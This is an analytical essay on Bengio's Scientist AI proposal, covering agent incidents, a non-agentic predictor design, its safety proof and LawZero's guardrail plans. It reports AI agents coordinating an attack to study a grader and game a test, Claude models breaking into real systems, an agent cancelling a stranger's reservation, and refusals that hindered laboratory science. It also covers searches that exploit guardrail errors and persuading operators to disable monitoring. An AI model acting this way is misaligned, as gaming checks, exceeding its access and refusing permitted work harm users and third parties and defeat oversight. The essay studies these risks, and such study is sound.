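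They also describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a service meant for installing software. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers in a test and wanted to learn how the automated grader worked so they could make their answers look legitimate. The grader checked only the answers, so the agents had no need to hide the shortcut.

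Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) suggests that this misbehaviour comes from how developers train AI agents. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they pick up patterns of goal-seeking along with the facts. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever earns a reward, such as a correct answer, a completed task or a rater's approval. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding ways to succeed may come to do both without anyone asking it to. Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses. If they are right, misbehaviour could become more severe as models improve, unless developers change the training.

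The OpenAI attack fits this account well because the agents behaved as if passing the test mattered more than following its rules. The police tip is weaker evidence because Claude was carrying out its assigned task, but in the wrong place.

Anthropic's reports come closest to the view that developers can make agents safe enough. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes an earlier set of cyber incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If that diagnosis is right, developers could fix much of the problem with better training, tighter access and closer monitoring, without giving up agents.

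Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which Claude broke into real systems, and no others as severe. In all four, Claude was told during a test that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic says the models kept to the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed what they had done. It considers such break-ins unlikely in ordinary use.

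The rate of four in 481 million is misleadingly low because many of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to attack anything. Since the task in the other 43 cases was to break into a network, the nine attacks there probably overstate the risk in everyday use. More worryingly, when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. Milder incidents also occur outside tests. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked a Claude-based agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another customer's reservation and couldn't restore it.

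These incidents are good evidence that combining open-ended goals with broad access leads to harm that a system without such access could not cause directly. They are much weaker evidence that agents will permanently escape human control. They also don't count against every agent. Eve, for example, can do little besides grow yeast, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues themselves listed narrow knowledge, a small range of actions and short planning horizons as ways to make an agent safer.

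### What science would lose

If a person needs an hour to read each result and approve the next test, the loss to science depends largely on how long each test takes.

| Test | Time alone | Time with approval | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a short proof or program | 1 minute | 61 minutes | 61-fold |
| Growing yeast | 24 hours | 25 hours | 4% |
| Following patients in a trial | 3 years | 3 years and an hour | Negligible |

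Medicine would lose least from forgoing agentic AI. An agent cannot make patients in a trial recover faster, and people have to approve the trial anyway. Identifying baricitinib as a possible COVID-19 treatment took far less time than testing it. Non-agentic AI that is better at reading the literature or predicting results would help more than an agent, because it could improve the choice of which drugs to test.

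The policy would hold back laboratory science considerably unless it allowed narrow robots such as Adam, in which case the loss would be small. Adam ran far more experiments than a technician could, and it didn't need internet access or an understanding of people. Predictors can replace some of these experiments in protein design, but most of biology lacks the data they need.

Mathematics and software are the hardest cases. If each one-minute test needed an hour for approval, the work would almost stop. A short program could pass attempts to a proof checker instead, but then the combined system is arguably an agent, even if the predictor inside it isn't. Whether mathematics could do without agents therefore depends partly on how "agent" is defined. A loop that can reach only a proof checker is about as harmless as an agent can be, and a ban that covered it would give up a great deal for very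 little safety.

AI researchers can also test ideas quickly, but their results can make the next model more capable and perhaps more dangerous. Agents would probably add more to AI research than to medicine, but Bengio most wants companies to hold back in AI research. In April 2026, he told Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that using an untrusted AI to design the next generation was the "most crazy, dangerous bet" in the field.

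The claim that science does not need agentic AI therefore looks mostly right for medicine, right for laboratory work if narrow robots are allowed, and unproven for mathematics and software.

### Who would bear the delay

Much of the harm from doing without AI agents would fall on patients. Suppose it meant that treatments saving 100,000 lives a year arrived six months later. About 50,000 people who might have lived would die. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by one in 160,000 would save as many lives on average. If the risk fell by more than that, the delay would be worth it.

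A much larger delay would change the answer. If the treatments would have saved ten million lives a year and came ten years late, the policy would have to lower the risk by 1.25 percentage points to make up for the delay. Bengio told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable, but by this arithmetic removing a 1% risk would not quite be enough. Counting future generations would again favour caution. Nobody can measure changes in risk this small, and the delay would be fairly certain to harm people who are ill now, in return for an uncertain benefit that everyone shares.

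The calculation also assumes that the risk falls. If one company gives up agents and its rivals don't, the risk barely changes and the company loses customers. Bengio compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts rationally for itself but the result is bad for everyone. Wiblin suggests that a leading company would fall behind if it moved 20% of its staff to Scientist AI and the project failed. A company that is already losing, he says, might see the project as a chance to overtake the others.

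Readers of the interview doubted that a predictor could compete. One imagined a war in which one army's AI system advises soldiers where to aim while the other's fires the gun itself. Another thought that even if a Scientist AI would put a superintelligence plan's chance of disaster at 88.5%, many developers would never ask for the estimate, and others would go ahead anyway to build superintelligence before reckless developers did.

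Bengio's answer to doubts about competitiveness is partly political. He wants a coalition of countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. He also thinks a Scientist AI might reason better than current models, because a system that has learned what causes what should cope better with unfamiliar situations. If so, companies would have a selfish reason to adopt it. This is possible, but the doubts are reasonable until a working system demonstrates it.

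### Training a predictor without a stake in the outcome

Earlier work on oracles mostly asked how to contain a superintelligence that might already have goals. Bengio and colleagues try instead to train a predictor that is very unlikely to develop any. In outline, their June 2026 design works as follows:

1. Software turns ordinary text into records of who said what. An article claiming that a drug works becomes "these researchers reported that the drug works". Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter as facts.
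2. For each reported claim, the model also has to estimate whether the claim is true, as part of explaining why someone made it.
3. Training moves the model's answers towards the probabilities that a fixed set of data supports. It never rewards or selects a version of the model for what its answers cause, even when developers choose which saved version to keep.
4. The finished predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers.
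5. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail asks the predictor how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the rise is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer.

Separating claims from facts would be valuable for reading science, where a published result may be wrong. A system that did this could learn that A-Lab's team reported 41 new compounds without treating the claim as true. However, the paper specifies only what the software for this step must achieve, not an algorithm for doing it.

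The rule against rewarding consequences is central to the design. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because predictions can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the probability the predictor announces, which can be anything from 25% to 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so the predictor could steer the number towards 5 while remaining calibrated.

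Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a symmetry condition. Up and down are mirror images here, so the predictor should treat them alike. If b(z) is the amount by which its forecast of "up" exceeds 50% when the number is z, then:

b(−z) = −b(z)

To steer towards 5, the predictor would have to push up at both 3 and −3, making b(3) and b(−3) positive, which the equation rules out. But it could still steer towards 0, because pushing down at 3 and up at −3 satisfies the equation. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which the paper doesn't analyse. An imperfect predictor will also make lopsided errors that break the symmetry, so Bengio and colleagues require symmetry only of the training process.

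### What the June 2026 proof shows

A perfectly trained predictor would give exactly the probabilities that its data support. Real training falls short of this. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that such training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the probability of a specified harm above a chosen limit even when used with its guardrail.

The proof groups possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal, as measured by the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. Then:

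probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof is short. No group can have a dangerous share above C × R, so the average over all the groups can't exceed it either. But if C were a trillion, the bound would be 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small, and nobody can currently calculate either.

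The case for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users badly, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

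They offer this only as an illustration, and its weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. If one predictor in 1,000 had a single false belief about what harms vulnerable people, that belief could cause all 10,000 errors, and R would be about one in 1,000. Current models often share mistakes, as the models' rankings of chemistry experiments showed. Bengio and colleagues reply that a false belief with such wide effects should conflict with other evidence, and that training penalises such conflicts. This should catch many such beliefs, but perhaps not one about something the data rarely cover.

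C should be small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared a feature that it rewards. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that C is small, though a search that found none would not prove it.

The argument also requires that nobody rig the data or the system's starting assumptions. The ideal predictor must be safe over a long series of answers, which is not guaranteed just because each answer is acceptable. If each of 1,000 answers raised the natural logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.01, and the effects added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. Finally, the proof measures safety by what the data support. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest predictor will miss it, and the theorem does not cover the resulting harm.

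### How agency could return

A goal-seeking process might develop unnoticed inside the network. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would have to appear in the system's verbal explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. They concede that some of what a network represents might never appear in these explanations, so the problem is only partly solved.

People could also restore agency on purpose. A short program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one, report what happened and repeat. Bengio described something close to this to Wiblin as his plan for a safe agent. The agent's goal would be visible in the code instead of hidden in a network's weights, which is an advantage, and each action would have to pass the guardrail.

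But a program that searches for successful actions will also find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 possible actions are harmful and the guardrail misses 1% of those. On average, one harmful action gets through. A program that picks an action at random will almost never choose it, but one that picks the most effective action will choose it whenever causing the harm is the most effective way to reach the goal, as it was with the gym waiting list. Lin and colleagues' predictor failed in a similar way when another model learned to write proposals that the predictor overrated. The June paper leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work.

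Another objection is that a non-agentic system can still act on the world through people who follow its plans. Bengio and colleagues would answer that a predictor without goals has no goal that recruiting people would serve, and that the guardrail can count persuading operators to switch off monitoring as a harm. This is a good answer to deliberate manipulation, but it helps less when people carry out a plan whose effects they don't understand and the predictor doesn't predict. Human approval adds little safety if the person approving the plan can't judge it.

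Predictions can influence events even if nobody intends them to. Suppose a pharmacy has a 20% chance of running out of a drug, but a published forecast of q makes people stock up and changes the chance to 0.2 + 0.6q. Announcing 20% raises the chance to 32%, and only a forecast of 50% is still right after people have read it.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking about an imaginary world in which the AI has no influence. The answer would be 20%, which gives the AI no opportunity to steer events but is wrong about the real pharmacy. The later paper instead proposes finding a forecast that remains true after release. There may be more than one, since a bank might survive if the forecast is calm and collapse if it is alarming, making either forecast accurate. Separate code would then choose between them by a published rule, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. Someone still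 has to decide which future the forecast will make more likely, but at least other people can inspect the rule.

The design does less to address misuse than any other objection. A predictor that honestly estimates which mutation would make a virus spread faster is useful to both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. The June paper excludes deliberate misuse from its guarantee, and Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. Filters can block some dangerous questions, but they can also hinder science, as Claude Opus 5.5's refusals in the test of laboratory predictions showed.

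### LawZero and the move to guardrails

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the system was intended as a guardrail for AI agents. It also reported that LawZero had raised $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. By April 2026 the total was about $35 million. Bengio hopes to raise hundreds of millions with government support, though a model to rival the largest would need billions. Some public money already supports the research, as the June paper's acknowledgements list NSERC, Canada's science and engineering funding council, and ARIA, a British government research agency.

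LawZero has two lines of experiments. In one, it trains small models from scratch with the new method and compares them with ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it adapts existing open models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees because those models have already learned to imitate people.

The 2025 proposal listed helping scientists as the first use of Scientist AI, ahead of guarding against unsafe agents. LawZero's near-term plan puts the guardrail first and a safe agent later. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. Separate code would then allow the patch, block it or ask a person.

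This change makes commercial sense, because companies are already building agents and a guardrail doesn't require them to stop. Making it also means conceding part of Gwern's argument. The record of machine-made hypotheses is little evidence of how well a guardrail would work, since judging whether a patch is safe is a different task from finding a treatment for Raynaud's disease.

Literature-based discovery and guardrails both have to identify rare cases. Suppose one proposed action in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and a guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It will block about 1,000 harmless actions for every harmful one. That would be far too many false alarms for choosing drugs to put through clinical trials, but a person or another program could review 1,000 blocked actions fairly easily, so the guardrail could still be useful.

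It also needs accurate probabilities, because it compares them with a threshold, and the confidence of the models in *SciPredict* did not indicate which of their predictions were reliable. Igoe and colleagues' small model shows that training can improve this where there are many past results to learn from, but there are almost no past catastrophes to train on.

Keeping the guardrail independent of the agent may be harder. According to Wiblin's summary, the same model could eventually serve as both, so that neither would learn to outwit the other. But the guardrail would then tend to approve the agent's mistakes, because it would be prone to the same ones. Lu and Bengio's design reduces this danger by surrounding the predictor with ordinary software controls, independent checks and monitoring that sends nothing back to the agent.
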